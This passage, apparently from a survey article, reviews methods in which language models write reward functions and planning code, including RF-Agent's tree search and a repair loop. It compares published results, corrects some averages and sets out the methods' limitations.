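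The table overstates the benefit of the repair loop, because the loop's prompts also contained a general list of mistakes to avoid, which the one-time prompt lacked. When Wang and colleagues kept this list but removed the specific warnings, repaired rewards reached 87.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7 percent on KeyCorridor. With only the success rate and average reward as feedback, repaired rewards reached 68.6 and 11.5 percent. The researchers then gave the one-time prompt the same list and a full description of the environment, and compared the two methods with three language models on both tasks. Repair improved the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

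The automatic diagnosis can be wrong too. In simulated running tasks, which reward speed and have no final goal, the program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000. It therefore warned of reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On a one-legged hopping task, agents trained this way scored 525, while agents given the same total amount of training with the environment's own reward scored 882.

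### Tree search over reward functions

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to search over reward functions. Each node contains a reward function and the results of training a policy on it. To expand a node, a language model changes the function's structure or weights, combines it with successful functions from elsewhere in the tree, draws on the history of changes that led to it, or writes a deliberately different function. The program trains a new policy on each function and scores the policy with a coded measure of task performance, such as running speed.

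The language model also estimates how likely each reward function is to produce an expert policy. This judge score helps choose which node to expand, because early functions often score close to zero on the task and are hard to tell apart. The judge score's weight shrinks as the search goes on, and the search uses only the coded measure to evaluate policies.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with two earlier systems on seven simulated robot tasks: Eureka, which repeatedly improves the best function found so far, and Revolve, which evolves a population of functions. Each system could try 80 reward functions. In the table, 0 is the result of training directly on the task measure and 1 is the result of a reward function written by experts. The columns without the cabinet task are calculated from the published scores for each task.

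| System | GPT-4o-mini, all tasks | Without cabinet task | GPT-4o, all tasks | Without cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, distorts the averages. The expert reward scored only 0.11 there and the task measure scored 0.04, so a policy that scored 0.79 counts as more than ten times as good as the expert's. Revolve's published average of 0.67 also appears to be an error, since its scores on the seven tasks average about 1.06. RF-Agent still comes first after both corrections, but by a smaller margin than in the published averages.

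This search takes a lot of computation because it trains a policy for every reward function it tries. It was limited to 512 functions on ten harder tasks with two robot hands. The method also needs a coded measure of success from the start, and that measure, like any other explicit reward, can be incomplete.

### Moving the judgement to design time

These methods move the need for judgement to the design stage rather than removing it. In Thought of Search, a person decides whether the code is right. In AutoToS, the tests contain the knowledge needed to decide this, and in RF-Agent, the task measure contains it.

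Having a language model write the reward function in code is still useful because one review can cover thousands of problems. But an undetected error in the program affects every problem in the domain. A separate validator catches illegal actions, but it will accept the same bad plans if its goal has the same omission as the generated goal test.

A more serious limitation is that somebody must first turn the task into states, actions and goals. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues for using language models to build planners instead of to plan, but acknowledges that this work has assumed the relevant features of a state are known. Its examples come from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. A program may be unable to determine whether a payment is possible until it receives an app's response, and a goal such as paying "all" friends covers an unknown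 number of people, which standard PDDL handles badly. The paper suggests generating a complete policy as code for such tasks, because a policy can gather information while it acts.

Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning*, formalise tasks in the programming language Rust instead of PDDL. This let them include a version of Pacman whose ghosts follow fixed rules, which would be hard to express in PDDL. A language model first describes a heuristic in English, then writes it as code, and can afterwards adapt it to a single problem. Tuisov and colleagues translated the successor functions and goal tests by hand because they considered the models of the time too unreliable for that step. The heuristics varied in quality. In Counters, a domain about adjusting numbers, none of them solved more than 12 of 20 problems, while an existing planner solved all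 20.

Newer models also weaken the case for generating code when there is only one problem to solve. *Planning in the LLM Era* cites tests in which GPT-5, writing plans directly, solved nearly as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 used far more computation, though, and it did worse when the names in the problems were obscured. For a single small problem with formal rules, it may be simplest to ask a model for a plan and check it with a validator. Generated code is more useful when many problems share the same rules, or when the problems are too large for the model to solve directly.
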